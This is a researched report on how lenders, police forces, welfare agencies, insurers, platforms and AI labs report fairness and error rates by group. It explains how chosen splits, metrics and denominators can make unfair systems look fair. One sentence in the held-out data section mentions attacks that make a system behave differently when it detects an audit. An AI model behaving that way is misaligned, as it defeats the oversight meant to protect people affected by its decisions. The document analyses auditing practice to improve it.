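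In one experiment, researchers trained four types of model on mortgage data from Boston to approve men and women at similar rates. They split the data at random into training and test sets, measured each model's gap in approval rates between men and women on the test set, and repeated this ten times with new splits. The table compares each model's average gap with its gap on the split where logistic regression looked best, although logistic regression had the largest average gap.

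| Type of model | Average gap between men and women, in percentage points | Gap on the chosen division |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 10.6 | 12.8 |
| Logistic regression | 20.1 | 6.7 |
| Random forest | 9.5 | 10.9 |
| Support vector machine | 9.0 | 8.4 |

A lender that wanted to use logistic regression could publish only the last column and truthfully say that its model had the smallest gap of the four, even though the model's average gap was about twice as large as the others'. On a smaller set of German credit data, the same type of model had an average gap of 9.2 points and a best result of 0.8.

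Models can also look fair in one place and not in another. Black, Gillis and Hall trained and tested models on applications from the county that contains Boston, then tested them in a more rural area nearby. The gap for logistic regression rose from 8.7 points to 30.6. A company that tested only in the city would have missed the larger gap.

Meding and Hagendorff (2023), in *Fairness Hacking*, describe two more ways to select a result. An organisation can keep one measure of fairness and choose which groups to compare, or keep the groups and try different measures. They demonstrated both on real data, including a US survey of medical spending with 134 characteristics that each divided people into two groups. With a 5% false-alarm rate, a fair model would show a significant gap on about seven of those characteristics by chance. A critic could report only those seven, while a company with an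 unfair model could report only the characteristics on which the model did well.

Statistical corrections for multiple tests mainly protect against a critic who runs many tests to find a gap. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the usual 5% significance limit by the number of tests. In the earlier hiring example, the gap in the finance jobs would arise by chance about 0.4% of the time. Correcting for all 23 ratios in a New York audit would lower the limit to 5% / 23 = 0.2%, and the gap would no longer count as significant. A company that wants to appear fair can therefore benefit from adding more comparisons and correcting for all of them.

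Black, Gillis and Hall point out that American courts have long required people who allege discrimination to show that a gap did not result from chance or a convenient choice of measure. They argue that companies claiming to be fair should have to meet the same standard. That seems right, particularly because the company has the data and can run hundreds of tests in private, while a rejected applicant usually has neither the data nor the model.

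Comparisons between models are reliable only on data that the developer did not use to build them. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, show that without such held-out data, even defining a less discriminatory alternative is fundamentally difficult. A model can appear both accurate and fair because it has fitted the quirks of its training data. Technical attacks can also make a system behave differently when it detects an audit.

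Figures from real decisions are less vulnerable to all these problems than pre-release tests. A lender can choose which test results to show, but it cannot repeat last year's lending to get a better sample. It can still choose the period, groups and definitions, unless someone else has already set them.

### Checks that make gaming harder

Fixed definitions limit which figures an organisation can choose to report. A rule for lenders might specify the reporting year, the groups, what counts as an application, and how to treat people who withdraw. Meding and Hagendorff recommend borrowing a practice from medical research, where scientists register their planned analysis before they see the results. Black, Gillis and Hall recommend the same. An organisation that registered its planned comparisons could still add others later, but readers would know which ones it had added.

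Where the right measure is disputed, an organisation could report results under every reasonable choice. *One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2024) proposes a version of this called multiverse analysis. If a lender's impact ratio is 1.00 under one definition but between 0.72 and 0.78 under nearly every other, readers have reason to be suspicious of the 1.00.

Definitions are easier to enforce if the organisation files application-level data and a regulator calculates the figures. The organisation then no longer chooses the formula, and the regulator can try other comparisons if the standard one looks odd. Individual records can also reveal signs of false reporting that a bank's overall percentage would hide, such as a loan officer whose applicants all decline to state their race, month after month.

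Gerchick and colleagues recommend that New York-style laws require employers to send their audits to a public agency, which would publish them in one place and in a standard format. They also want old audits to remain available, which would let readers notice when a company changed its method in the same year its results improved.

Regulators also need to check that the records are true. New York's health department compares hospitals' reports with its other databases and has reviewers examine a sample of medical records. A small random sample can reveal false records. If 5% of a hospital's records contain a false diagnosis, reviewers who check 60 have about a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95). The reviewers must choose the records themselves, because a hospital that knew which ones they would read could correct only those.

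Checking the figures probably adds to the delay before publication. The New York State Department of Health's *Adult Cardiac Surgery in New York State 2013-2015* (2018) came out more than two years after the last operation it covered. Hospital figures may still be useful after two years, but a company may have replaced its AI model several times by then. A regulator could publish provisional figures quickly and correct them after the checks, as statistical agencies do with economic data.

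Checking records for accuracy would not catch a surgeon who turns away frail patients or a lender that cuts approvals in group A, because their figures are accurate. Regulators can detect this behaviour better by counting a wider group of people. Dranove and colleagues discovered the shift towards healthier patients because they studied everyone who had a heart attack, not only those who had surgery. Regulators could similarly count everyone who enquires about a loan, so that people the lender discourages stay in the figures. Lenders would have to record many more conversations, and the March 2026 executive order instead asks the CFPB to consider excluding enquiries from mortgage data. A cheaper alternative is for a regulator to send pairs of test customers with similar finances and different racial backgrounds to ask about a loan, and compare the replies.

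Publishing several figures together also makes gaming harder, because a trick that improves one will often worsen another. If the lender rejects the 150 weakest applicants it would previously have accepted in group A, the approval rates become equal, but group A's remaining borrowers will repay more reliably. A reader who sees equal approval rates alongside a wider gap in repayment has reason to ask whether the lender is holding group A to a stricter standard. If the lender instead approves 60 people in group B who cannot afford their loans, group B's defaults will rise, though the increase may take several years to appear in the figures.

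## Police, welfare agencies and health insurers

Police forces and welfare agencies often know how many people their software wrongly flagged, but not how many it could have flagged. Without that denominator, nobody can calculate an error rate for any group. A lender, by contrast, can report its approval rate for a group because it knows how many people in the group applied.

### From scan to stop in London

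Police using live facial recognition point cameras at a busy street and compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of people they are looking for. By March 2026, 13 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales were using it, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science research office.

London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) usually had 17,000 to 19,000 faces on its watchlists in 2026. Its facial recognition software scores how closely each passing face resembles each watchlist image, and alerts officers if a score reaches a set threshold. An officer then compares the images and decides whether to stop the person. The stop may lead to an arrest, a check on someone under court conditions, or nothing. If a face triggers no alert, the Met deletes its biometric data immediately.

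The Met's 2025 annual report on live facial recognition covers the year to September 2025. *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* (Jacques, 2025) gives totals of 203 deployments and 2,077 alerts. According to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*, the cameras scanned more than three million faces, and the deployments led to 962 arrests. Ten alerts were false, eight of them for Black people. Officers did not stop four of the ten people and spoke to the others for less than five minutes.

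The Met puts its false alert rate at 0.0003%, or about one in 300,000 faces scanned. About 0.5% of alerts, or one in 200, are false. The rate per face measures a passer-by's risk of a false alert, but an officer deciding how far to trust an alert needs the rate per alert. The report does not break down either rate by ethnicity.

### Who walked past the cameras

The campaign group Big Brother Watch called it "disturbing" that 80% of the people wrongly flagged were Black. The Met replied that the sample was very small and that any imbalance was "not statistically significant".

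The 80% figure is the share of the ten false alerts that involved Black people, not an error rate. To calculate an error rate, the Met would have to divide the eight false alerts by the number of Black people scanned, which it does not know. The table shows the rates that the same ten alerts would give for different crowds, assuming three million scans.

| Black share of people scanned | False alerts, Black people | False alerts, everyone else | Ratio of the two rates | Chance of eight or more in ten if the rates were equal |
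|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.5% (as in London's population) | 1 in 51,000 | 1 in 1.3 million | 26 | 0.0004% |
| 30% | 1 in 113,000 | 1 in 1.05 million | 9 | 0.2% |
| 50% | 1 in 188,000 | 1 in 750,000 | 4 | 5% |
| 80% | 1 in 300,000 | 1 in 300,000 | 1 | 68% |

The ratio is also unstable because it is based on so few cases. If two of the eight Black people had been white, the ratio for a crowd that was 30% Black would have been 3.5 instead of 9.

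Ten cases are still some evidence. If we treat the alerts as independent, a standard 95% confidence interval for the Black share of false alerts is 44% to 97%. The Met's statement about significance is therefore hard to accept unless Black people made up at least 44% of those scanned, more than three times their share of London's population.

Nobody has counted the crowds, but the deployment locations give some indication of their makeup. More than half of the 2024 deployments were in areas with above-average Black populations, according to the London Assembly's *New report by Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause* (2026). For 2025, SE Londoner puts the share at almost half. If half of the crowds matched London's average, the other half, in the above-average areas, would have had to be about 75% Black for the crowds overall to be 44% Black. That seems unlikely, though people on a shopping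 street often live elsewhere.

A real difference in false alert rates could result from who is on the watchlist, even if the software recognises Black faces as well as others. A false alert happens when a passer-by resembles someone on the watchlist, and people tend to look more like others of the same ethnicity and sex. If Black people are over-represented on the watchlist, Black passers-by have more chances of a false match. To separate the effect of the watchlist from that of the software, the Met would also have to publish the watchlist's ethnic make-up.

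Deleting the scans protects privacy, but the Met could estimate how many people of each ethnicity it scans without keeping anyone's face. Observers beside the van could record the perceived ethnicity of a random sample of passers-by, much as Airbnb's research partner does from guests' photos. A sample of 1,000 would give the Black share of that crowd to within about three percentage points. The force has been slow to produce even counts that are easier to make. In 2024 it told StopWatch, a group that monitors policing, that it could not break down its officers' engagements with the public by ethnicity (Rizvi, 2024, *Live facial recognition used by Met police is ineffective, says monitoring group*).

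### What the deployment record adds

The Metropolitan Police also publishes a table, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), which gives the place, watchlist size, threshold, alerts, arrests and estimated number of faces for each deployment up to 16 October. It lists 17 false alerts but has no column for ethnicity, so readers can compare results between places such as Croydon and Oxford Circus but not between ethnic groups.

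Some rows contain mistakes. One gives the false alert rate in Uxbridge as 0.00008%, but one false alert among 12,308 faces is 0.008%. A row for Catford lists 13 true alerts and one false alert but gives the total as 13.

A more important problem is how the Met classifies alerts that it never resolves. The table lists about 50 unconfirmed alerts as true and none as false, although it has a column for each. If a third of those 50 were mistakes, the number of false alerts would roughly double. The record also cannot include people on the watchlist whom the cameras failed to recognise, because they triggered no alert.

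Smaller forces have even less to report. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reports that British Transport Police scanned more than 500,000 faces in a London trial and had one false match. A breakdown of errors by ethnicity would therefore attribute 100% of them to one group.

### The same software in a controlled test

A test can supply the missing denominator because the researchers choose who walks past the cameras. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) reports a test that the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, ran for the Met and South Wales Police. Volunteers of known ethnicity walked past the cameras at five real deployments in 2022. The laboratory later ran the video against a watchlist of 178,000 other people, so any match with a volunteer was false. The volunteers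 made about 4,000 walks, and the table shows how many volunteers the software wrongly matched at least once.

| Threshold | Asian (26% of walks) | Black (29%) | White (45%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.58 | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| 0.56 | 8 | 22 | 3 |

At a threshold of 0.56, Black volunteers were about eleven times as likely as white volunteers to have a false match, after allowing for their shares of the walks. At 0.60 and above, Mansfield found no statistically significant imbalance and judged the system equitable. The Metropolitan Police relies on this result, and says in *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* that it never sets the threshold below 0.6 and typically uses 0.64.

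The surveillance researcher Pete Fussey objects that the claim depends on "just seven false matches", Biometric Update reports. The seven people were falsely matched at 0.60 under slightly different camera settings. Four were Asian, three were Black and none was white. With so few cases, a real difference between groups could easily fail to reach significance. There were no false matches at 0.64, so the test could not show whether the groups' rates were equal.

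The laboratory knew who was scanned but observed too few errors, while the Met has observed more errors but does not know who was scanned. The laboratory test involved about 700 million comparisons between a face and a watchlist image (4,000 × 178,000). With a watchlist of 16,000, the Met's three million scans would involve 48 billion. At that scale, false alerts occur even at the Met's usual settings. Eight in ten of them involved Black people, which fits the pattern the laboratory saw at lower thresholds. Together, the two sources make a real disparity more likely than either does alone.

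Raising the threshold also makes the software miss more people on the watchlist. When the laboratory added the volunteers to the watchlist, the software recognised them on 85% of their passes at 0.60 and 79% at 0.64. With the revised settings at 0.60, it recognised Black women 83% of the time and everyone else 90%, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051).

When errors are more common, a test can measure the gap directly. The laboratory also tested different software that police use to search the Police National Database for a suspect's photo. DIGIT, a technology news site, reported that at one setting the software produced false matches in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. That gap is too large to reasonably attribute to chance.

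### The UK's model for benefit advances

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) knows who applies for benefits, so it is better placed than the police to report outcomes by subgroup. New claimants of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, wait about five weeks for their first payment and can ask for an advance. The department uses a machine-learning model to select requests that may be fraudulent, and staff then review them.

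In February 2024 the department analysed whether the model treated groups differently and found a "statistically significant outcome disparity" by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The public learned of the results that December, when *The Guardian* reported on a redacted copy of the analysis that the legal charity Public Law Project had obtained through a freedom of information request. The department maintained that the system raised no immediate concerns about discrimination, because a person always makes the final decision.

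The analysis did not cover race, sex, religion, sexual orientation, pregnancy or gender reassignment. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending, had warned in 2023 that the department had limited ability to test for unfair effects, partly because many claimants skip the optional questions about their background.

The department also blacked out details such as which age groups the model wrongly selected more often, so readers knew that some groups were at a disadvantage, but not which ones or by how much. The department said fraudsters could exploit these details, but that is a weak reason for hiding group totals. As Cofone and Strandburg argue, such totals tell applicants too little to trick a system.

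Even a complete release could mislead if it used the wrong denominator. Suppose the model assesses 9,000 British claimants and selects 450, of whom 225 turn out to be honest. It also assesses 1,000 foreign claimants and selects 100, of whom 50 turn out to be honest. Half of the selections are wrong in both groups, so a table of mistakes per selection would show no disparity. But the model wrongly selects 2.5% of all British claimants and 5% of all foreign claimants.

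Calculating the actual false positive rate would also require a count of the honest claimants the department never investigated. As with rejected loan applicants, a random sample could provide an estimate, but some honest people would face an extra check.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested its welfare model, Smart Check, for bias before adopting it and let outsiders examine the results. The city built the model to decide which welfare applications needed investigation. It used 15 characteristics, and developers trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. They left out nationality and similar traits, but other characteristics can act as proxies for them. Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* published a joint investigation of the project in 2025.

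The first version wrongly flagged people with a non-Dutch nationality or a non-Western migration background more often than others. The developers responded by reweighting the training data, which means making some past cases count for more than others. In the standard version of this method, each case from group g with result y receives the weight

w = P(g) × P(y) / P(g, y)

Suppose past investigations found a problem in 200 of 400 cases concerning migrants (50%) and 180 of 600 concerning Dutch people (30%), which is 38% of all 1,000 cases. Each migrant's case with a problem gets a weight of 0.4 × 0.38 / 0.20 = 0.76, and each one without a problem gets 0.4 × 0.62 / 0.20 = 1.24. Once the Dutch cases are weighted the same way, the rate is 38% in both groups, and the model no longer learns that migrants are riskier.

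Reweighting removed most of the measured bias against migrants in tests on past cases. When the city tried the model on about 1,600 real applications in 2023, the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also flagged more applications than caseworkers did, but was no better at finding those that deserved investigation. The city abandoned the project.

One likely reason for the reversal is that the developers had balanced the model using past investigations, which covered people caseworkers suspected rather than a random sample of applicants. Chance may also have contributed, because dividing 1,600 applications into groups leaves few wrongly flagged people in each.

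If Amsterdam had published only the corrected results from past cases, Smart Check would have looked fair. The trial was more informative because it covered everyone who applied and the city could find out applicants' nationality and sex from its own records. The trial also compared the model with the caseworkers it would have assisted, a comparison that few of the reporting regimes require.

### Prior authorisation in Medicare Advantage

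Medicare is the US federal health insurance programme for people who are disabled or at least 65. Many of them choose Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays a private insurer to cover them. These insurers often require prior authorisation, meaning a doctor must get their approval before treating the patient. Insurers now use software for part of this approval process.

The federal agency that runs the programme, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), created two reporting duties in 2024.

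| | Equity analysis | Overall figures |
|---|---|---|
| First due | 1 July 2025 | 31 March 2026, for decisions made in 2025 |
| Groups compared | Enrollees with a low income or a disability, against those without | None |
| Level | Each plan | Each contract, which may cover several plans |
| Contents | Shares of requests approved, denied, and approved after appeal; time taken to decide | Much the same, plus a list of services that need approval |

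In the equity analysis, people count as low-income if they get federal help with drug costs or also qualify for Medicaid, the programme for poorer Americans. They count as disabled if they first joined Medicare because of a disability. Insurers already have this information, so they do not have to collect or estimate it. The analysis does not cover race. Each insurer must post its analysis on its website in a machine-readable file that anyone can open without an account.

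In November 2025, CMS proposed abolishing the equity analysis, a few months after the first postings were due. The proposal left in place a separate rule that requires insurers to publish overall figures. Without the equity analysis, the public would see how often an insurer denies care, but not whether it denies poor or disabled people more often.

Both duties require insurers to report one set of percentages for all medical services combined. A Senate subcommittee reported in 2024 that UnitedHealthcare, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, denied 10.9% of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022, while it was automating more of its reviews. Such requests are a small part of the total, so even if denials doubled, the overall rate would hardly change. CMS proposed in late 2024 that insurers break down the equity analysis by service, but did not adopt the change.

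The comparison also fails in plans that enrol only people who qualify for both Medicare and Medicaid. Everyone in such a plan counts as having a low income, so the plan has no higher-income members to compare them with. An insurer could deny far more requests in that plan than in its ordinary plans without the difference appearing in any plan's analysis.

Groups with the same denial rate may also receive different numbers of denials per person. Suppose 1,000 low-income enrollees make 3,000 requests in a year and 1,000 others make 1,500, and the insurer denies 6% of each. The low-income group receives 180 denials and the other group 90. Low-income enrollees may make more requests because they are sicker and need more care, but the requirement to ask still delays or stops their treatment twice as often. Neither duty requires insurers to report denials per enrollee, and neither covers care that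 doctors never request because they expect a refusal.

Appeal figures are especially easy to misread. KFF, a health policy research organisation, analysed data that insurers filed with CMS for 2023. Insurers decided nearly 50 million requests and denied 3.2 million of them, or 6.4%. Patients or doctors appealed 11.7% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of those. Successful appeals therefore made up 82% of appeals, about 10% of denials and 0.6% of all requests. The 82% suggests that many denials were mistakes, although people probably appeal the least justified denials first. An insurer could use the same data to report 0.6% as "approved after appeal", and most readers would take that to mean its denials almost always stand.

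### Lists of systems

Some governments publish a list of the algorithms they use but not the results. New York City's Local Law 35 of 2022 requires city agencies to report each year on the tools they use to make or support decisions that affect the public. The entries describe what a tool is for, what kind of data it uses and whether a vendor supplied it. One entry covers a model the city's child welfare agency uses to choose which open investigations get an extra review. The list doesn't show how many families the model selected or how many of them were Black.

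Amsterdam and Helsinki opened public registers in 2020, the Dutch government has a national one, and US federal agencies publish inventories of their AI uses. These lists cost far less to produce than outcome figures and expose nobody's personal data. They also help people ask better questions, since someone has to know that a model exists before requesting a fairness analysis of it under a freedom of information law.

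A complete register of public systems would also let anyone work out what share of them have published outcomes by group. This can't be done for the tools covered by New York's hiring law, because nobody keeps a list of them. Agencies could make the count easier by adding three numbers to each register entry, broken down by group where they hold the data: how many people the system assessed, how many it flagged, and how many of those flags staff later found to be wrong.

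## Platforms and AI labs

A social media platform holds every post its software assessed, so it has the total needed to calculate error rates, which police cameras don't provide. It still has to decide what counts as a mistake, and it seldom knows its users' ethnicity.

### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report on content moderation, which includes removing posts, restricting their visibility and suspending accounts. According to the European Commission, the reports must give the accuracy and error rate of automated moderation. Platforms with at least 45 million EU users must break these figures down by the EU's 24 official languages.

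Each platform chose its own layout until the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced a common machine-readable template, starting with data from July 2025. The template includes three measures of automated moderation. Accuracy is the share of the software's decisions that were right. Precision is the share of posts it acted against that broke the rules, so low precision harms people whose posts the platform wrongly removes. Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the software caught, and when it is low, people are harmed by harassers the software missed.

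In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) checked the first reports that eight large platforms produced using the template. The reports cover the second half of 2025.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Breakdown provided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 24 languages |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | 24 languages |
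| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | 22 languages |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 7 languages |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | By country |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | By country |
| YouTube (users' content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | By country |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | None |

Facebook's seemingly contradictory figures are possible if rule-breaking posts are rare. Suppose 100 posts in a million break the rules, and the software removes 54 posts, 52 of them correctly. Its precision is 96% and its recall is 52%. Its accuracy is still 99.995%, because the 2 posts it wrongly removed and the 48 it missed add up to only 50 mistakes in a million decisions.

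TikTok must have calculated accuracy differently. Its reported figure of 91.8% seems to exclude nearly all the harmless posts that its software correctly left alone. At its reported precision and recall, every 100 correct removals come with about 2.5 wrong removals and 6.6 missed posts. Accuracy across those 109.1 posts is 91.7%, and counting the harmless posts left alone would raise it.

The same calculation for Snapchat gives a minimum accuracy of 89.6%, but Snapchat reported 84%, so its three figures cannot describe the same set of decisions. YouTube's recall figure, taken literally, means its software caught about one in 670 rule-breaking posts. YouTube reported almost perfect recall for advertisements, so it probably used a different definition for users' content.

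Changes over time are also hard to interpret. TikTok (2025) reported 99.2% accuracy for the first half of the year, and its next report gave 91.8%, which implies about ten times as many errors per decision. But removals also rose from about 27.8 million to 112 million, partly because TikTok counted comments for the first time, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. The lower accuracy may reflect worse software or a change in how TikTok measured it.

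Meta has published two different precision figures for Instagram. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* puts global precision at more than 87%, which could mean that almost one removal in eight was wrong. Its EU report for the second half of 2025 gives 97%, which would mean about one in 33. The global figure covers all removals, while the EU figure covers only automated moderation, but readers cannot tell how much of the difference this explains.

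### Large and small languages

Moderation software usually has fewer examples to learn from in languages with few speakers, and platforms employ fewer people who can check its decisions in them. The resulting errors would barely change the overall error rate. If a platform removed a million posts, 5,000 of them in Maltese, and 20% of the Maltese removals were wrong compared with 4% of the rest, the overall error rate would be 4.08%.

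Only Facebook and Instagram supplied figures for every official language, while X covered seven. Trujillo and colleagues count LinkedIn among the platforms that reported by language, but elsewhere in the paper they say it reported by country. Snapchat explained that it does not generally track the language of posts. Figures by country are a poor substitute because they combine Ireland's few Irish-language posts with its many English ones, and Belgium has three official languages.

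Figures by language are most useful for comparisons within one platform. Facebook's precision in Maltese should be comparable with its precision in German if Meta used the same method for both, but it may not be comparable with TikTok's precision in Maltese. The necessary sample is also manageable. If precision is around 96%, checking about 370 randomly chosen removals would measure it to within two percentage points. For 24 languages, that is fewer than 9,000 checks.

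Recall is much harder to measure because the missed posts are mixed in with the harmless ones. If one post in 10,000 breaks the rules, reviewers would have to read about a million random posts to find 100 violations. A platform can reduce the work by concentrating on posts that users reported or its software flagged, but the result depends on how it chose them. In a small language with few reports and weak software, this method could miss the same posts that the moderation system missed.

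A legal requirement to report outcomes by language rather than ethnicity has practical advantages. A platform can usually detect the language of a post without knowing anything about its author, so reporting by language avoids the EU's restrictions on ethnic data. Language also affects how well the software works, so a gap between languages suggests a remedy, such as more training data or more moderators who speak the language.

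Figures by language can miss ethnic disparities. Figures for official EU languages leave out Arabic and Turkish, which millions of people in the EU speak. Groups that share a language may also write it differently, and a single figure for English would hide differences in how often models label each group's posts as offensive. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019) found that models trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets by African Americans as offensive as other tweets.

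### Checking the reports against the database

The DSA also created a public database of individual moderation decisions. Platforms must submit a statement of reasons for each restriction without undue delay. *Automated Transparency* (2024), a legal and statistical study of the database, says it can be regarded as raw data, which outsiders can analyse. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) counted 353 million statements from eight social media platforms in its first 100 days.

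Each statement gives details such as the type of content, the rule it broke and whether software made the decision, but omits the post and its author. The closest it comes to a group label is an optional field for the post's language, and platforms seldom use the optional fields, according to research summarised in *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026). Even if platforms always filled in the language, readers could count removals in each language but not how many were mistaken, because they cannot see the removed posts.

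Researchers could at least use the database to check the totals in the platforms' reports. Trujillo and colleagues compared the database with the reports for actions that platforms took on their own initiative under their terms and conditions.

| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
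| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.8 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| YouTube (users' content) | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |
| X | None | 20.9 million |

Facebook's report and database totals are within about 7% of each other, but YouTube's report contains roughly 176 times as many actions as its database entries. Snapchat's database entries include 1.76 million actions that followed notices of illegal content, while its report includes 2,961.

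The two sources also differ on automation. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but labelled no database entry as fully automated. X labelled nearly all its entries as manual, even though it had supposedly acted on the content the same day users posted it. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) had described similar contradictions at all three platforms before the template came in.

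Trujillo and colleagues suspect that platforms prepare the two sets of figures through partly separate processes. They recommend clearer definitions and automatic checks before publication. The European Commission says that the template makes it easy to compare the volume of decisions across platforms. The format does allow this comparison, but it is too early to rely on the numbers for it. Some early reports have also changed. Snap, Snapchat's parent company, first published its report on 27 February 2026 and replaced it on 1 April with *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026).

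Appeals provide some evidence of mistakes that doesn't rely on a platform's own accuracy test. Users filed 165 million internal appeals in two years, and platforms reversed their decisions in 30% of them, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission reported on implementation of user speech rights*. eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports that independent dispute bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved in the first half of 2025. As with health insurers' appeals, neither percentage is an error rate for all decisions, and the totals combine every language.

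### Meta's housing advertisements

The DSA requires platforms to disclose error rates but sets no maximum. Meta's settlement with the US Justice Department over housing ads, however, set numerical targets. The department had alleged that Facebook's algorithms discriminated when choosing who saw the ads. Under the settlement, which a court approved in June 2022, Meta paid a $115,054 penalty and agreed to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System, according to the department's page on the case.

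An advertiser chooses broad criteria, such as a city, and Meta's software selects which eligible people see the ad. Each time the software can show someone an ad, it holds an auction that takes into account the advertiser's bid and how likely that person is to respond. The ad can therefore reach mostly men or mostly white people even if the advertiser wanted a mixed audience.

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, explain how the new system works. Meta first calculates each group's share of all the advertisements shown to eligible users over the previous 30 days. After a housing advertisement starts running, the system compares those shares with the groups' shares of its impressions, meaning the number of times Meta has shown it. It then raises or lowers the bids for particular users to bring the two closer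 together. Meta calls the difference "variance", though it is not the statistical quantity of that name:

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − delivered share|

If men and women each account for 50% of eligible impressions, but men account for 40% of delivered impressions and women for 60%, the variance is ½ × (0.10 + 0.10) = 10%. Meta uses the sex that users state on their profiles, estimates race from surnames and postcodes, and adds noise to the results to protect privacy.

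The targets set the percentage of housing advertisements that must stay within a variance of 10% or 5%. Guidehouse, an outside consulting firm, checked the results every four months. Its *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) gives the following results for May to August 2024.

| Characteristic and maximum variance | Target, 300 or more impressions | Result | Target, over 1,000 impressions | Result |
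|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target. In an earlier period, it had narrowly met the targets for race. Guidehouse reported 81.3% against a target of 80.1%, and 58.8% against a target of 56.8%.

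Guidehouse's calculations matched Meta's exactly, but Guidehouse worked from totals that Meta supplied. It did not have the underlying records for the period, so it created artificial data to test Meta's methods. Those tests showed that the results were sensitive to how Meta converted probabilities into racial categories, though Guidehouse considered Meta's 50% cut-off reasonable. Meta proposed and paid Guidehouse, but the Justice Department had to consent to the choice.

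### What the targets allowed

A small group can face a severe shortfall when the variance is only 10%. Suppose Black users account for 15% of eligible impressions but receive 5% of an advertisement's impressions, and the other ten points go to white users. The variance is 10%, so the advertisement meets the looser limit, although Black users receive a third of their share. Even at the 5% limit, they could receive 10% instead of 15%, or two-thirds of their share.

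Impression counts also don't show how many people saw an advertisement. Imana and colleagues give the example of an advertisement shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, which counts as equal delivery to men and women when measured by impressions.

The targets count every advertisement above the minimum size equally, so Meta could in principle have met them while exempting its largest campaigns. Imana and colleagues estimated the possible effect using 32,867 political advertisements, because Meta publishes more data about those. The 81% target for race would allow Meta to exempt the largest 19% of advertisements, which would leave out 79% of impressions. The researchers found no evidence that Meta did this, but Guidehouse's published percentages would not have revealed it.

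To test the system itself, they bought 36 pairs of identical advertisements with budgets of $20 each. They labelled one advertisement in each pair as housing, which switched the system on. None of the advertisements was really for housing, because leaving the label off a housing advertisement breaks Meta's rules. In the 18 pairs that tested race, variance was always above 10% without the system and always below 10% with it.

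The method makes that result look somewhat stronger than it is. Meta does not disclose the eligible shares, so the researchers estimated them by averaging the delivery of the advertisements that had used the system, and those advertisements were bound to be close to their own average. Still, advertisements for golf and for a Black hair product reached similar audiences, which would be hard to explain unless the system was working.

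Meta's system also reduced the number of people each advertisement reached by 9.8% on average and raised the cost of reaching each person by 12%. In four of six comparisons for the hair product, both groups saw less of the advertisement. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, calls this "leveling down" and argues that nobody benefits when a platform closes a gap this way. Imana and colleagues also tried dividing an advertiser's budget between demographic groups in advance, which reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system.

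Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit advertisements, where it has no public targets and the effect appears weaker. Without the system, 60% to 65% of the people who saw the hair advertisement were Black. Labelling it as housing reduced this to 43% or 44%, but labelling it as employment or credit reduced it only to between 55% and 60%. This test used only one advertisement and three audiences, so it doesn't reliably measure the difference, but it is a reason to ask for Meta's own figures.

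When the parties agreed on the targets, the U.S. Department of Justice announced that court oversight under the settlement was due to last until 27 June 2026. The department's case page lists five reports by Guidehouse, the last from October 2024 with an update that December. The page was last updated in January 2025, about a year and a half before the oversight was due to end.

### What AI labs report by group

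When AI labs release a model, they usually publish a system card, sometimes called a model card, that describes its abilities and risks. The figures by group in these cards come mainly from tests. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 and Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4, both from 2025, include results from the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. A typical question describes a grandfather and grandson and asks which one is forgetful. If the text doesn't say, the right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model that picks the grandfather has relied on a stereotype.

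Labs also test political even-handedness. For *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of requests that approached the same topics from opposing political positions. Another model judged whether each pair of answers was equally helpful, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%. The test compares political positions in invented requests, so it does not measure how Claude treated real conservatives and liberals.

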